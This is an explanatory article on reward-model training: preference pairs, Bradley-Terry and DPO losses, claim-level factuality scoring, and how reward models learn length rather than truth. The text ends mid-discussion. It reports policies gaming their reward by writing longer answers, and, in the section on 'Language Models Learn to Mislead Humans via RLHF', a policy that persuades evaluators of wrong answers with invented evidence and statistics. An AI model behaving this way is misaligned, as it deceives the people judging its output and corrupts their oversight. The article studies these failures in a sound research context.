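# Training reward models on generated text that varies in length and factuality

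## Reward models, preference pairs and the measurement of factuality

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single numerical score, which should be higher for better answers. Chatbot developers train reward models because nobody can write a formula for a good answer, but most people can pick the better of two. The training data therefore consists of preference pairs, each containing two answers to the same prompt, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Developers use the trained model's scores in place of judgments from whoever marked the pairs, either to select answers or to train another language model (the policy) to write answers that score well.

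A developer who wants a reward model's score to reflect factual accuracy needs pairs in which the chosen answer is the more accurate one. Language models can write such answers cheaply and do much of the checking. But the two answers in a pair rarely differ only in accuracy. One is usually longer, more detailed or more confident in tone, and a reward model trained only on these pairs may learn to score that difference instead.

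### From pairs to scores

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual way to build a reward model. The developer adds a small linear layer on top of an existing language model. This layer converts the model's internal representation of the last token (a word or a piece of one) into the score.

The training rule comes from a model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every item has a hidden positive strength, and that the chance of a judge preferring a to b is a's share of their combined strength. If each strength is written as e raised to a score r, the share becomes

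P(a preferred to b) = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b)) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)),

where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. The loss for one pair is

loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)),

and training adjusts the model's weights to lower the average loss over all pairs.

Suppose the chosen answer scores 1.5 and the rejected one 0.5. The difference is 1 and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the model gives the labeller's choice a probability of 73% and the loss is 0.31. If the labeller had preferred the other answer, the same scores would give that choice a probability of 27% and a loss of 1.31. The loss curve is steeper there (a slope of 0.73 against 0.27), so pairs the model gets wrong change its scores more during training than pairs it gets right.

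The predicted preference between two answers to the same prompt depends only on the difference between their scores, so scores of 101.5 and 100.5 give the same prediction as 1.5 and 0.5. More generally, *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that adding any quantity that depends only on the prompt leaves every predicted preference unchanged. A score of 1.5 for an answer about history therefore can't be compared with a score of 0.5 for an answer about medicine.

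The loss also uses little of what the labeller may have known. Lambert notes that even when labellers grade answers on a scale, the most common practice is to keep only which answer they preferred. Meta included the strength of the preference in the loss for Llama 2 but dropped it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains. Without it, a pair of answers that are 95% and 90% accurate gets the same label as a pair that are 95% and 30% accurate. The label also omits the reason for the preference, so if the chosen answer is both more accurate and forty words longer, the model can lower the loss equally well by rewarding accuracy or length.

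Labellers often rank several answers at once, and each ranking yields many pairs that overlap heavily, so the number of pairs in a dataset overstates how much independent evidence it holds. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, reports rankings of four to nine answers per prompt, which give between 6 and 36 pairs. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass. They fixed this by processing all pairs from one prompt together.

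### How developers use the scores

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N sampling, in which the policy generates N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one without changing the policy.

In reinforcement learning the policy does change. It writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm shifts the policy's weights towards answers that score higher. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the policy's starting point, so that the quantity to maximise is the average of

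r(answer) − β · log(π(answer) / π_ref(answer)).

Here π is the probability that the policy gives the answer, π_ref is the probability that a copy of the policy frozen before training gives it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty is needed mainly because the reward model is accurate only on text resembling its training data, and without the penalty the policy soon produces text unlike that data.

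Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which the same researchers introduced, does without a separate reward model. They started from the known solution of the penalised problem above and solved it for the reward, which comes out as β · log(π / π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Since the Bradley-Terry formula needs only score differences, that term cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

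loss = −log sigmoid(β · log(π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)) − β · log(π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected))).

In direct preference optimization (DPO), the policy trains directly on the preference pairs and acts as its own implicit reward model. This removes the need for a separate reward model but gives no protection against bad pairs. If length predicts the label, DPO can learn that correlation as readily as a separate reward model can.

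*RRC* (2026) divides current reward models into discriminative models, which return a number as described above, and generative models, a newer family that writes out a judgement in words. Developers can also use an ordinary language model as an AI judge by prompting it to compare two answers.

### Measuring factuality claim by claim

A long answer is seldom entirely true or entirely false. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) found in *FActScore* that ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and that 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported pieces. They proposed scoring each piece separately. A program or a person splits the answer into short claims that can each be checked alone, looks up evidence for every claim, and counts the claims that the evidence supports.

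If an answer contains T claims and the evidence supports S of them, its factual precision is S/T and its detail level is S. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "detail level", which comes from earlier work. An answer with 20 claims, 15 of them supported, has a factual precision of 75% and a detail level of 15. Precision alone favours caution, because a single safe sentence can reach 100%. Some metrics therefore combine precision with a measure of how much the answer covers. The best known is F1@K.

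Three tools recur in this literature, and they differ mainly in what they count as a claim. FActScore extracts everything a text asserts and checks it against Wikipedia, which suits the biographies that Min and colleagues designed it for. SAFE (Wei and colleagues, 2024) checks claims with Google Search, after rewriting those with unclear references such as "his films" and dropping those it classifies as irrelevant. VeriScore (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) also searches Google but extracts only claims that a source could confirm or refute, leaving out opinions, advice and fiction. When VeriScore's own developers compared it with SAFE, annotators preferred VeriScore's lists of claims in 93% of cases.

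The procedure is thorough but slow. *VeriFastScore* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes an average VeriScore run in which a 14-sentence answer yielded 23 claims. Each claim needed its own search and verdict, and the whole run took roughly 60 calls and 100 seconds.

Min and colleagues define support relative to a chosen source, such as Wikipedia, so a true claim that the source omits counts against the answer. A supported claim may also be irrelevant to the prompt. When Amatya and colleagues filtered out irrelevant claims, precision fell by 4 to 15 percentage points for every training method that produced long answers.

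### Length, claims, style and truth

People use "longer", "more detailed" and "more informative" almost interchangeably, and a well-written answer easily passes for a correct one. For building pairs the differences matter. Consider some invented answers to the question "What is the Eiffel Tower?", with words standing in for tokens:

| Answer | What changed | Words | Claims | Supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
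| The Eiffel Tower stands in Paris, opened in 1889 and has three visitor levels. | (starting point) | 14 | 3 | 3 |
| The Eiffel Tower stands in Paris, opened in 1925 and has three visitor levels. | truth | 14 | 3 | 2 |
| The Eiffel Tower stands in the city of Paris, opened in the year 1889 and has a total of three visitor levels. | length | 22 | 3 | 3 |
| The iron Eiffel Tower in Paris opened in 1889 and has three visitor levels. | number of claims | 14 | 4 | 4 |
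| Ah, Paris's Eiffel Tower! It opened in 1889 and has three whole visitor levels! | style | 14 | 3 | 3 |

The top two answers would make a clean pair for teaching truth because they differ only in a date. If the false answer were also chatty, it would be impossible to tell from the label whether the preference was due to factuality or chattiness.

Detail level counts only supported claims, so changing 1889 to 1925 lowers it from 3 to 2 even though the answer asserts as much as before. To match a flawed answer to an accurate one in detail level, a developer has to add a true claim to the flawed answer, which will probably make it longer. Holding the total number of claims fixed is easier, but it controls for how much an answer asserts rather than for its detail level.

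In real answers, too, length doesn't determine how many claims a text makes or what share of them is supported. In the biographies that Min and colleagues collected, ChatGPT and the search-based PerplexityAI wrote answers of almost equal length (154.5 and 151.0 words on average), but PerplexityAI's contained more claims (40.8 against 34.7) and had higher precision (71.5% against 58.3%). Song and colleagues ran VeriScore on stories written by a language model, which were the longest texts in their collection at 34 sentences each but contained only 0.03 verifiable claims per sentence, or about one per story.

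The number of claims, unlike the number of tokens, depends heavily on the tool that counts them. *Embedding Trust* (2025) compares two ways of splitting biographies. FActScore's method produced about 100 atomic facts per answer, while the other produced about 28 segments. A detail level of 30 therefore means little unless the splitter is named, and both answers in a pair should always be split with the same tool.

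Style covers tone, formatting and word choice. Lambert illustrates it with a blunt reply and a warm reply to someone panicking about a presentation, both of which recommend practice and rest. He describes preference training as largely a matter of such qualities. This is a reason for caution when adding factuality to an ordinary preference dataset, because much of the existing signal concerns style.

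### Why developers generate the answers, and what can go wrong

The most obvious reason to score factuality automatically is the cost of checking it by hand. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, cite estimates that a professional takes about nine minutes to check one generated biography and that checking 505 of them costs about $2,000. Their own method uses no human labels. They sampled several answers to each prompt from one language model, scored each answer's claims automatically, and paired the answers in every possible way, marking the one with the higher truthfulness score as chosen. Ten biographies for each of 296 people gave up to 13,320 training pairs. Checking those 2,960 biographies by hand would have taken about 440 hours and cost nearly $12,000 at those rates.

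Generated answers also resemble the text that the reward model will later score. For InstructGPT, OpenAI had labellers compare outputs from its own models, mostly from the one it then trained further with reinforcement learning. A developer can also generate a second version of an answer with one wrong date or half the detail, which no archive of human writing supplies.

Min and colleagues found that in all three systems they studied, the later parts of a biography were much less accurate than the earlier parts. A model that keeps writing will therefore tend to add supported claims while its precision drops. If sampled answers are ranked by precision, the shorter one will often win, whereas ranking them by level of detail will often favor the longer one. Length then predicts the label in both cases, but in opposite directions, even if nobody intended it to.

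A confounder is a property of the dataset, such as text length, that correlates with both factuality and the label, so its effect can be mistaken for the effect of factuality. A shortcut is an easily detected property that the trained reward model uses to predict labels in place of the intended one. A dataset may contain a confounder that the reward model never uses as a shortcut, and accuracy on the same dataset won't show whether it does.

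In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained reward models on PRISM, a dataset in which people rated answers from 21 language models. The reward models came to favour the output of particular language models, apparently recognising them by their style. This shortcut is not directly related to length. The learned preferences broadly matched the human ones, so they helped on most pairs. But performance on pairs outside the training data dropped substantially when a person had rejected the answer of a generally better-liked model.

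## How a reward model learns length instead of truth

Four separate faults can lead a reward model to score length when its developer collected the pairs to teach accuracy. First, the more factual answer may also be the longer one in most of the pairs. Second, the people or programs that labelled the pairs may prefer long answers. Third, length is far easier to detect in a text than truth. Fourth, the model may be unable to tell a true answer from a false one, because it never learned the fact and isn't given the evidence. All four make the score rise with word count, but treating them as one problem called "length bias" with one repair doesn't work, as a small invented dataset shows.

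### Two faults in 1,000 pairs

Pairs are agreeing if the more factual answer is also the longer one, and conflicting if it is the shorter one. Suppose a dataset holds 800 agreeing and 200 conflicting pairs. The labellers chose the more factual answer in 95% of the agreeing pairs but in only 60% of the conflicting ones, choosing the longer answer in the other 40%. So they care about facts, but they also like long answers.

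In the agreeing pairs, the labellers chose the longer, more factual answer 760 times. In the conflicting pairs, they chose the shorter, more factual answer 120 times and the longer, less factual one 80 times. The rule "the longer answer wins" therefore correctly predicts 760 + 80 = 840 labels, or 84%, while "the more factual answer wins" correctly predicts 760 + 120 = 880, or 88%. A reward model that scores answers only by length can therefore look almost as accurate as one that scores them only by factuality.

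If the developer balances the dataset, with 500 pairs of each kind and the same labellers, length predicts 475 + 200 = 675 labels (67.5%) and factuality predicts 475 + 300 = 775 (77.5%). The gap widens to ten points, but length still does much better than chance because the labellers still like it. The figure for factuality also drops, because the dataset contains more of the pairs on which these labellers do badly. A disappointing accuracy on a balanced dataset therefore need not mean that the labellers' judgment got worse.

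If the labels always followed the facts, length would predict 80% of them in the unbalanced set and exactly 50% in the balanced set.

The Bradley-Terry formula turns these percentages into weights. For two answers a and b, let F be +1 if a is the more factual and −1 if b is, and let L be +1 if a is the longer and −1 if b is. Suppose the reward model's score difference is

r(a) − r(b) = w_F · F + w_L · L.

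To predict a choice with probability p, the difference has to equal log(p / (1 − p)). If a is the more factual answer of an agreeing pair, both F and L are +1, and in a conflicting pair L is −1. The best fit therefore satisfies

w_F + w_L = log(0.95 / 0.05) ≈ 2.94

w_F − w_L = log(0.60 / 0.40) ≈ 0.41,

which gives w_F ≈ 1.68 and w_L ≈ 1.27. Neither equation contains the number of pairs of each kind. The fit is the same for 800 and 200 as for 500 and 500, so balancing does nothing for a model that can read both properties. Its weight of 1.27 on length is an accurate record of what the labellers liked, and only different labels will remove it.

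A model that can't detect factuality behaves differently because it can adjust only w_L. The best value is log(0.84 / 0.16) ≈ 1.66 in the unbalanced set and log(0.675 / 0.325) ≈ 0.73 in the balanced one. Balancing removes the part of the weight that came from the correlation between length and factuality, which is more than half, and leaves the part that came from the labellers' preference for length.

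| Pairs (agreeing / conflicting) | Labels | Length alone predicts | Factuality alone predicts | Weight on length if the model can't read factuality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 / 200 | as given | 84% | 88% | 1.66 |
| 500 / 500 | as given | 67.5% | 77.5% | 0.73 |
| 800 / 200 | always follow the facts | 80% | 100% | 1.39 |
| 500 / 500 | always follow the facts | 50% | 100% | 0 |

Balancing pairs and fixing labels therefore correct different faults, and if the model can't detect factuality, doing only one of them still leaves a substantial weight on length. The problem can be worse in practice than in this example, because L records only which answer is longer, while a real reward model's score can keep rising with every added sentence, and a policy can keep adding them.

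### How strongly real reward models follow length

The best-known measurements come from *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023). The researchers trained reward models on three open datasets of preferences for helpful answers, starting each time from LLaMA-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters. WebGPT contains 19,600 human comparisons of long answers to general questions. From Stack, they took 100,000 pairs of answers from technical question-and-answer sites, with upvotes as labels. RLCD contains 40,000 synthetic pairs, made by prompting a language model for good and bad replies (for instance, by adding "generate unhelpful outputs") and labelling each reply by its prompt.

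For each dataset, they counted how often the preferred answer was the longer one. They also had each reward model score sets of eight answers to the same prompt and computed the correlation between score and length, where 1 means that scores rise perfectly with length and 0 means that the two are unrelated. Then they balanced the pairs by length and trained again. They grouped the pairs by length difference in steps of ten tokens and discarded the surplus until the chosen answer was longer by a given amount, such as 20 tokens, as often as it was shorter by that amount.

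| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels that favour the longer answer | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Accuracy of the reward model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation of score with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Accuracy after balancing | 52.6% | 61.9% | 73.1% |
| Correlation after balancing | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.62 |

The imbalance is small, far below the 84% of the invented dataset, and it is smallest in WebGPT, where the scores follow length most closely. This is possible because a correlation measures how closely the scores track length, not how much they change with it. A model that has learned a slight preference for long answers and hardly anything else will show a high correlation. The WebGPT model seems to be close to that. Its accuracy is less than six points above that of the length rule, and after balancing it is barely better than guessing.

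Balancing worked best on Stack, where the correlation with length nearly disappeared and accuracy stayed well above 50%, so the labels there must carry some signal other than length. It barely helped on RLCD, and Singhal and colleagues don't establish why. The good replies may have differed from the bad ones in something that usually accompanies length, such as the amount of detail. Discarding pairs removes the correlation between length and the label within the dataset, but a model that has learned to reward detail will still score long answers higher elsewhere, because they tend to be detailed. Someone building pairs for factuality should expect this problem, since adding true claims to an answer usually lengthens it.

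Another repair, which didn't target length, added pairs in which an answer that had lost its original comparison was labeled better than a random answer to a different prompt. This lowered the correlations to between 0.35 and 0.43 without reducing accuracy on any of the three datasets. A model can't separate these pairs by length alone, so it has to judge whether the answer fits the question, though not whether it is true.

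Singhal and colleagues trained policies on these scores with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. To see what had raised the reward, they sorted the answers into 20-token length bands and compared the reward within each band before and after training. Improvement within bands accounted for 2% of the total reward gain on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The rest came from a shift towards longer answers. On Stack, the starting model's answers were already close to the length limit, so there was less reward to gain from writing more.

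They then threw the reward model away and rewarded length by itself, with the formula

reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|,

which peaks at a chosen target (156 tokens for WebGPT, 120 for RLCD, 250 for Stack). A panel of 12 simulated annotators, built on OpenAI's models, compared the results with answers from the untrained policy. The policy trained on length won 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. With the learned reward models the figures were 58%, 58% and 63%.

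So rewarding length alone produced nearly all the gains of reward models trained on tens of thousands of preferences. The researchers acknowledge that the simulated annotators may favor long answers, but that can't be the whole explanation. On WebGPT and RLCD, picking the longest of eight answers from the untrained policy gave longer texts than the length reward did, but those texts won only 48% and 52% of comparisons. Removing the penalty for drifting from the starting policy also lengthened answers on those two datasets and lowered win rates. A policy rewarded for length but kept close to its original way of writing seems to add useful content.

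The two kinds of policy were not quite equal in the direct comparisons that Singhal and colleagues report in the first version of the paper. The policy trained on length won 48%, 43% and 48% of the time against the one trained on the learned reward. They caution that their findings may not carry over to larger closed models or to goals other than helpfulness. Nobody in these experiments checked whether the answers were true, so the results show that a reward model can look useful while having learned little beyond length, but not that it prefers long falsehoods to short truths.

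*Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) described the same pattern in Anthropic's dataset of preferences for helpful and harmless replies. It plotted reward against length for 4,000 model outputs and reported a strong relation, but the Pearson correlations in its appendix are more modest, at 0.39, 0.28 and 0.18 for reward models built on three different language models. Even with Alpaca, whose reward model had the weakest correlation, reinforcement learning raised the average output length from 513 to 689. In a separate test on summaries, removing the drift penalty raised the average length from 51 to 220, and GPT-4 preferred the short summaries 58% of the time.

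Shen and colleagues treat length as a confounder and suppose that annotators tend to prefer long answers. They did not measure this tendency, and their data can't separate its effect from that of unbalanced pairs. They trained a small second model alongside the reward model to absorb the length signal, then discarded that model. This lowered the three correlations to 0.30, 0.22 and 0.15, and Alpaca's output length to 586. They say the method reduces the bias but may not eliminate it.

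### Why length is easier to learn than truth

Unbalanced pairs and biased labels explain why length helps a reward model predict the labels, but not why the model so often learns length instead of features that predict them better.

A reward model learns length more easily than truth partly because length is a single property, while truth involves many separate facts. At the start of training the two scores in a pair are close together, so all pairs pull on the weights about equally hard. In the invented dataset, 840 pairs pull the weight on length up and 160 pull it down, a net upward pull of 680 pairs. The opening date of the Eiffel Tower might decide one pair in the thousand, and what the model learns from it doesn't help with a pair about the boiling point of ethanol. Unless the underlying language model already has some general internal signal for truth that training can strengthen,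 the reward model has to learn factuality one fact at a time, with a tiny pull from each. Length is also easy to detect. A language model needs to track each token's position in the text, so the representation of the last token probably reflects the answer's length before reward training begins.

Singhal and colleagues recorded the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's for every training pair, at each of several passes through the data. For most pairs the difference stayed near zero, meaning the model never learned to separate them. Among the pairs it did separate confidently, the longer answer had won in the overwhelming majority. Most of what the model learned apparently came from this fairly small group of easy pairs. When the model was confidently wrong, it had nearly always given the longer answer a higher score when the labeller had chosen the shorter one.

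Those experiments are three years old. The most detailed recent evidence is from Verhoeven and colleagues, who asked which preferences a reward model can predict for pairs it has never seen and which it gets right only after training on them. They used about 58,000 pairs from PRISM and 137,000 from Community, a dataset in which people chose the best of four answers from the same language model. For each dataset, they drew 25 overlapping subsets and trained a reward model on each, so that every pair was in the training data of 20 models and held out from the other five. They split the data by person to keep anyone's preferences from leaking between the training and held-out pairs.

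For each pair, the researchers took the average probability that the 20 models trained on it gave to the person's actual choice, and subtracted the average from the five models that weren't trained on it. If the averages were 0.9 and 0.4, for example, the difference of 0.5 would measure how much the pair had to be memorised. A difference near zero means that the models learned nothing from the pair that they couldn't learn from the rest. The researchers also annotated the answers for 84 properties, including length, complexity, politeness, emotion and compliance with the request, and trained a small network to predict the differences from these properties.

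The models apply a preference for longer answers too widely. They tended to predict a person's choice of the longer or more complex answer without having trained on the pair, but depended much more on having trained on it when the person had chosen the shorter or simpler one. A separate analysis of PRISM, using automatically discovered features, found that training on a pair made the most difference when the chosen answer was very brief, sometimes a single word. Similarly, the models generalised to preferences for answers that comply with a request but had to memorise the cases in which a person preferred a refusal.

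A large enough model could also memorize the 200 conflicting pairs in the invented example as exceptions. If it does, its training accuracy will rise as if it had learned to follow the facts, but it will still judge new conflicting pairs by length. Only conflicting pairs kept out of training can show whether the model learned to follow the facts or memorized the exceptions.

The models also memorised the wrong comparisons. Verhoeven and colleagues found that they memorised most where people had a strong preference, because the loss can safely fall further on such pairs by driving the two scores apart. Ideally, a reward model would memorise hard, close comparisons and handle the obvious ones by rule. The finding is less certain for PRISM, where the researchers had built the strength of preference into the training objective, but the pattern also appeared in Community, where they had not. The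 preference for particular language models that they saw in PRISM can't arise in Community, because all the answers there have the same source. In Community, the models instead learned an accidental feature of the dataset, namely whether a person had joined in a second wave of recruitment aimed at people with less education.

The main weakness of this evidence is scale. The researchers started from a Llama model with one billion parameters and trained only a small add-on equal to about 2% of that number, whereas the best current reward models are substantially larger. They repeated a reduced version of the study with a three-billion-parameter model. Its memorisation figures correlated strongly with the earlier ones, and it memorised slightly more while doing little better on unseen pairs. The researchers decline to extrapolate beyond ten billion parameters. The individual estimates are also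 noisy, because there were only five held-out models per pair. The researchers note that their results are associations, since they did not edit the inside of a model to see whether its scores changed. None of their groups of properties measures factual accuracy, so the study can show that length generalises too well but not how badly truth generalises by comparison.

### When the model can't tell which answer is true

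A reward model is usually given only the prompt and the answer, so to prefer 1889 to 1925 as the year the Eiffel Tower was completed, it must have the date stored in its weights. The label may come from a person with an encyclopaedia or a program with a search engine, but the model never receives the evidence they used. Even careful labelling does not solve this problem for obscure facts.

A reward model can learn to rank answers by length even when it can partly judge factuality. Suppose the labels always follow the facts in the same 800 agreeing and 200 conflicting pairs, and the model's estimate of which answer is more factual is right in 70% of pairs, whichever answer is longer. Choosing the longer answer is right in 80%. The best Bradley-Terry weights are then log(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85 for the model's estimate and log(0.8 / 0.2) ≈ 1.39 for length. Because length has the larger weight, it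 decides every pair, so the model gets all 800 agreeing pairs right and all 200 conflicting pairs wrong.

The training has worked correctly here, and the labels contain no errors. The model has some factual knowledge but has correctly learned to let length override it, because this gives 80% accuracy, more than its knowledge alone would. In a balanced dataset, the weight on length would be zero and the model would be right in 70% of both kinds of pair. To exceed 70%, it would need more factual knowledge or access to the evidence, which neither balancing nor better labels can supply.

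A dispute about *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024; RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback) centres on what happens when the evidence is missing altogether. The paper starts from earlier findings that people under time pressure approve flawed answers if they are assertive or verbose. A reward model trained on such people's choices would favour the same answers, and a policy trained on that reward model might learn to exploit this. The main test was a reading task with passages of about 5,000 tokens. A policy built on Llama 2 picked one of two answers to a question about the passage and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with two different reward models, one based on human verdicts on such arguments and the other on general chatbot preferences. Then 35 paid evaluators had three minutes with the passage to judge which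 answer was right.

Training barely improved the policy's accuracy, but the evaluators approved its answers more often, by 6.0 percentage points with the task-specific reward model and 9.4 with the general one. On questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, the share of answers they accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% and from 46.7% to 70.2%, respectively. The evaluators found its invented evidence more convincing than before, in one case because it now included statistics. Wrong answers had also become more specific, and readers take that kind of detail for knowledge. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness directly instead, accuracy improved and the policy misled people far less.

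Critics who examined the published code objected that the reward model could not learn to reward correct answers because it was never given the passage. It received only the question, the two options and the policy's argument, from which it could learn only what a convincing argument sounds like. The policy did receive passages, but the code cut them so short that, by the critics' estimate, nearly nine in ten no longer contained enough to settle the question. The critics reran the training with the general reward model, using a newer Llama model, changed prompts and the full passage for both the policy and the reward model. Accuracy rose to about 70%. When they kept the new model and prompts but withheld the passage from the reward model and shortened it for the policy, as in the original code, the policy learned little and stayed close to chance. They concluded that the original result came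 from an unrealistic set-up, not from standard training as the paper claims. They did not repeat the study with human evaluators or rerun the other reward model.

The original team replied that they had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to simulate real evaluators, who often lack the time to check a long source. They added that cutting long inputs is common practice and that they had never rewarded deception as such. An appendix table in the paper lists the reward model's inputs, and the passage isn't among them, but the main text doesn't discuss the omission.

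The critics seem to be right about what the experiment shows. Even in a hurry, the study's evaluators could look things up in the passage, while a reward model without the passage can't. The increase in accepted errors is therefore poor evidence of what ordinary preference training does when the reward model has the material it needs. But the experiment's unrealistic set-up is familiar from work with factuality data. A developer who labels answers with the help of web search and then trains a reward model on only the prompt and answer also withholds the evidence behind the labels.

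## Generating answers that differ in factuality and detail

The shortcuts a reward model can learn depend partly on how its developer produced the answers. If a strong model wrote every chosen answer and a weak model wrote every rejected one, the reward model can learn to recognise the strong model's writing. If every rejected answer is a rewrite, it can learn to detect rewriting. The usual methods all change more than an answer's truth, so a developer has to know what else each method changes.

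### Sampling one model several times

A language model picks each word partly at random, so the same prompt gives different answers on different runs. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024) used this in *Beyond Under-Alignment* to build pairs of biographies of famous people. They scored and paired the samples using FActScore, much as Tian and colleagues had, and threw out pairs with equal scores. This left 2,777 pairs written by Llama 3 8B and 2,730 by Llama 2 7B.

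When two answers come from independent runs of the same model, one is truer than the other by luck. For example, the model may be unsure of a date and guess right only once. The errors are therefore ones the model actually makes, and both answers share its general style. But the answers also differ in everything else that varies between runs. *EAVer* (2026), which describes a system for checking claims by web search, lists what can differ between two independent runs of that system besides the verdicts: the number of searches, the documents found, the way the text is split into claims, the notes and the length.

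Many of these pairs also contain hardly any difference worth learning. *RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a user wants help smearing someone and both samples comply. An AI judge still preferred one of them with a probability of 0.58, a stronger preference than it showed on most pairs in the dataset.

A common variant uses a reference answer as the chosen response and the model's own sample as the rejected one, assuming that the sample is wrong. Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026) tested this assumption in *Style-Debiased DPO*. They trained Llama 3 8B on synthetic text about 265 long articles, then built 52,582 such pairs from questions about the articles. An AI judge rated about two thirds of the rejected answers as factually correct, and 85.2% of those in a second dataset about facts that change over time. When the rejected answer is correct, the model learns from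 the pair only to prefer the reference answer's length and wording.

DPO with its original settings lowered accuracy on questions about the articles from 56.2% to 52.8% at best, and on the changing facts from 88.5% to 73.8%. Keeping only the pairs whose rejected answer was wrong brought accuracy on the article questions back to 56.5%, no real improvement on the starting model, presumably because those pairs also differed in style. Yamamoto and Kawahara got a clear gain (59.2%) only when they reversed the label on the factually correct rejected answers, so that the two style signals cancelled out. These experiments trained policies, but a separate reward model would be trained on the same faulty pairs.

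### Contrasting a strong source with a weak one

A developer can make answers more likely to differ in quality by generating them from two sources of unequal strength. *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback* (2023), which introduced the ALMoST method, assumes that a larger model gives better answers than a smaller one, and that a model with more examples in its prompt gives better answers than one with fewer. The researchers sampled answers from LLaMA models in various configurations, labelled them by these rules and kept 13,000 comparisons after filtering.

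The survey *From Instructions to Intrinsic Human Values* (2023) says that synthetic feedback lowers labour costs and avoids biases that humans introduce. The second advantage is doubtful for ALMoST, because its rules come from observations of which models people prefer. The rules are also too crude for judging factuality. A larger model is more accurate on average but can still be wrong where a smaller one is right, and it will probably write more fluently and in more detail whether or not it is right.

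For RLCD, Yang and colleagues used the same model for all answers and labelled each one by whether its prompt had asked for a good or a bad reply. They recommend making the two prompts differ as much as possible in the target property while keeping their wording as similar as possible, ideally changing only a single word, such as "harmless" to "harmful". When these aims conflict, they suggest that similar wording often matters more.

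According to the RLCD paper, the method makes labels more accurate but produces pairs that lie further from the boundary between good and bad. When a seven-billion-parameter model generated the data, human raters preferred the policy trained on RLCD pairs to one trained on pairs the same model had judged (5.88 against 3.12 for helpfulness). With a 30-billion-parameter model, the scores were nearly equal, at 4.51 and 4.49. Built-in labels seem to help most when no competent judge is available.

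Matched prompts can still produce answers that differ in length. The preferred answer was the longer one more often in RLCD than in the other two datasets that Singhal and colleagues studied. Yang and colleagues didn't test factuality. A prompt that asks for an untruthful answer might produce a refusal, a joke or an absurd mistake, all of which are easier to detect than an ordinary error.

Zhang, Song and colleagues (2025) generated the answers in *OpenGenAlign* with different models, without assuming which model was better. For each prompt, they picked two of 12 models at random, had OpenAI's o3 compare the two answers three times and took the majority verdict. The tasks were answering questions from web pages, describing restaurants from structured data and summarising news, with 11,000 training pairs each. In a sample of 300 pairs, the majority of three human annotators agreed with o3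 on 81%.

Random drawing keeps any model from always winning, but a stronger model will still win more often, and Verhoeven and colleagues' results suggest that a reward model can learn to recognise the stronger model. A developer can test for this by predicting each label from the names of the two models alone. The labels in OpenGenAlign also combine four criteria: hallucination, comprehensiveness, verbosity and attribution. The prompt gave more weight to the first two, so a complete answer with one invented detail may beat a sparse answer with none. Zhang and colleagues' reward model predicted 85.9% of o3's labels on held-out pairs. This is higher than o3's agreement with people and may partly reflect o3's own preferences.

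### Answering with and without evidence

The same model can write an open-book answer, with relevant documents in its prompt, or a closed-book answer from memory. The open-book answer should be more accurate because the model can copy details such as dates from the documents instead of guessing them. It may also be longer, contain citations and repeat phrasing from its sources, all of which a reward model can detect without checking any facts.

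*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) avoids some of that by comparing answers to the same question based on the same documents. It covers 100 questions, each with six variants of retrieved material, and 3,600 comparisons between answers. If the documents contain the answer, the researchers compare responses on whether they attempt one, then on faithfulness to the documents, correctness and completeness, in that order, and the first difference decides the label. If the documents don't contain the answer, declining to answer wins. Discarding ties left 1,220 pairs. The researchers recorded which criterion decided each pair, so they can separate pairs decided on truth from pairs decided on completeness, which the single combined label in OpenGenAlign doesn't allow.

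### An early worked case

In *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering*, Rosset, Zheng and colleagues (2023) combined several of these methods and had people check the results. To train a small reward model (220 million parameters) for long answers, they started with 905,000 Stack Exchange questions, used upvotes as labels, and added pairs built on explicit principles they called axioms.

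For relevance, they ranked answers to a question above answers to related questions. For groundedness, they ranked ChatGPT's open-book answers above its closed-book answers, and answers based on relevant passages above answers based on irrelevant ones. For thoroughness, they had ChatGPT merge the two most upvoted answers and ranked the merged answer above less popular answers.

To vary truthfulness, the researchers gave ChatGPT a single prompt with three instructions. ChatGPT first listed the verifiable claims in an open-book answer. It then changed some of them into believable falsehoods by inverting their meaning, changing numbers or substituting related concepts. Finally, it rewrote the answer to include the false claims, with both obvious and subtle flaws. Simpler requests had failed because models trained to follow instructions resisted writing falsehoods. The researchers ranked the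 falsified answer below both the original open-book answer and the closed-book answer.

They used a different loss from the Bradley-Terry one:

loss = max(0, λ − (score(chosen) − score(rejected))).

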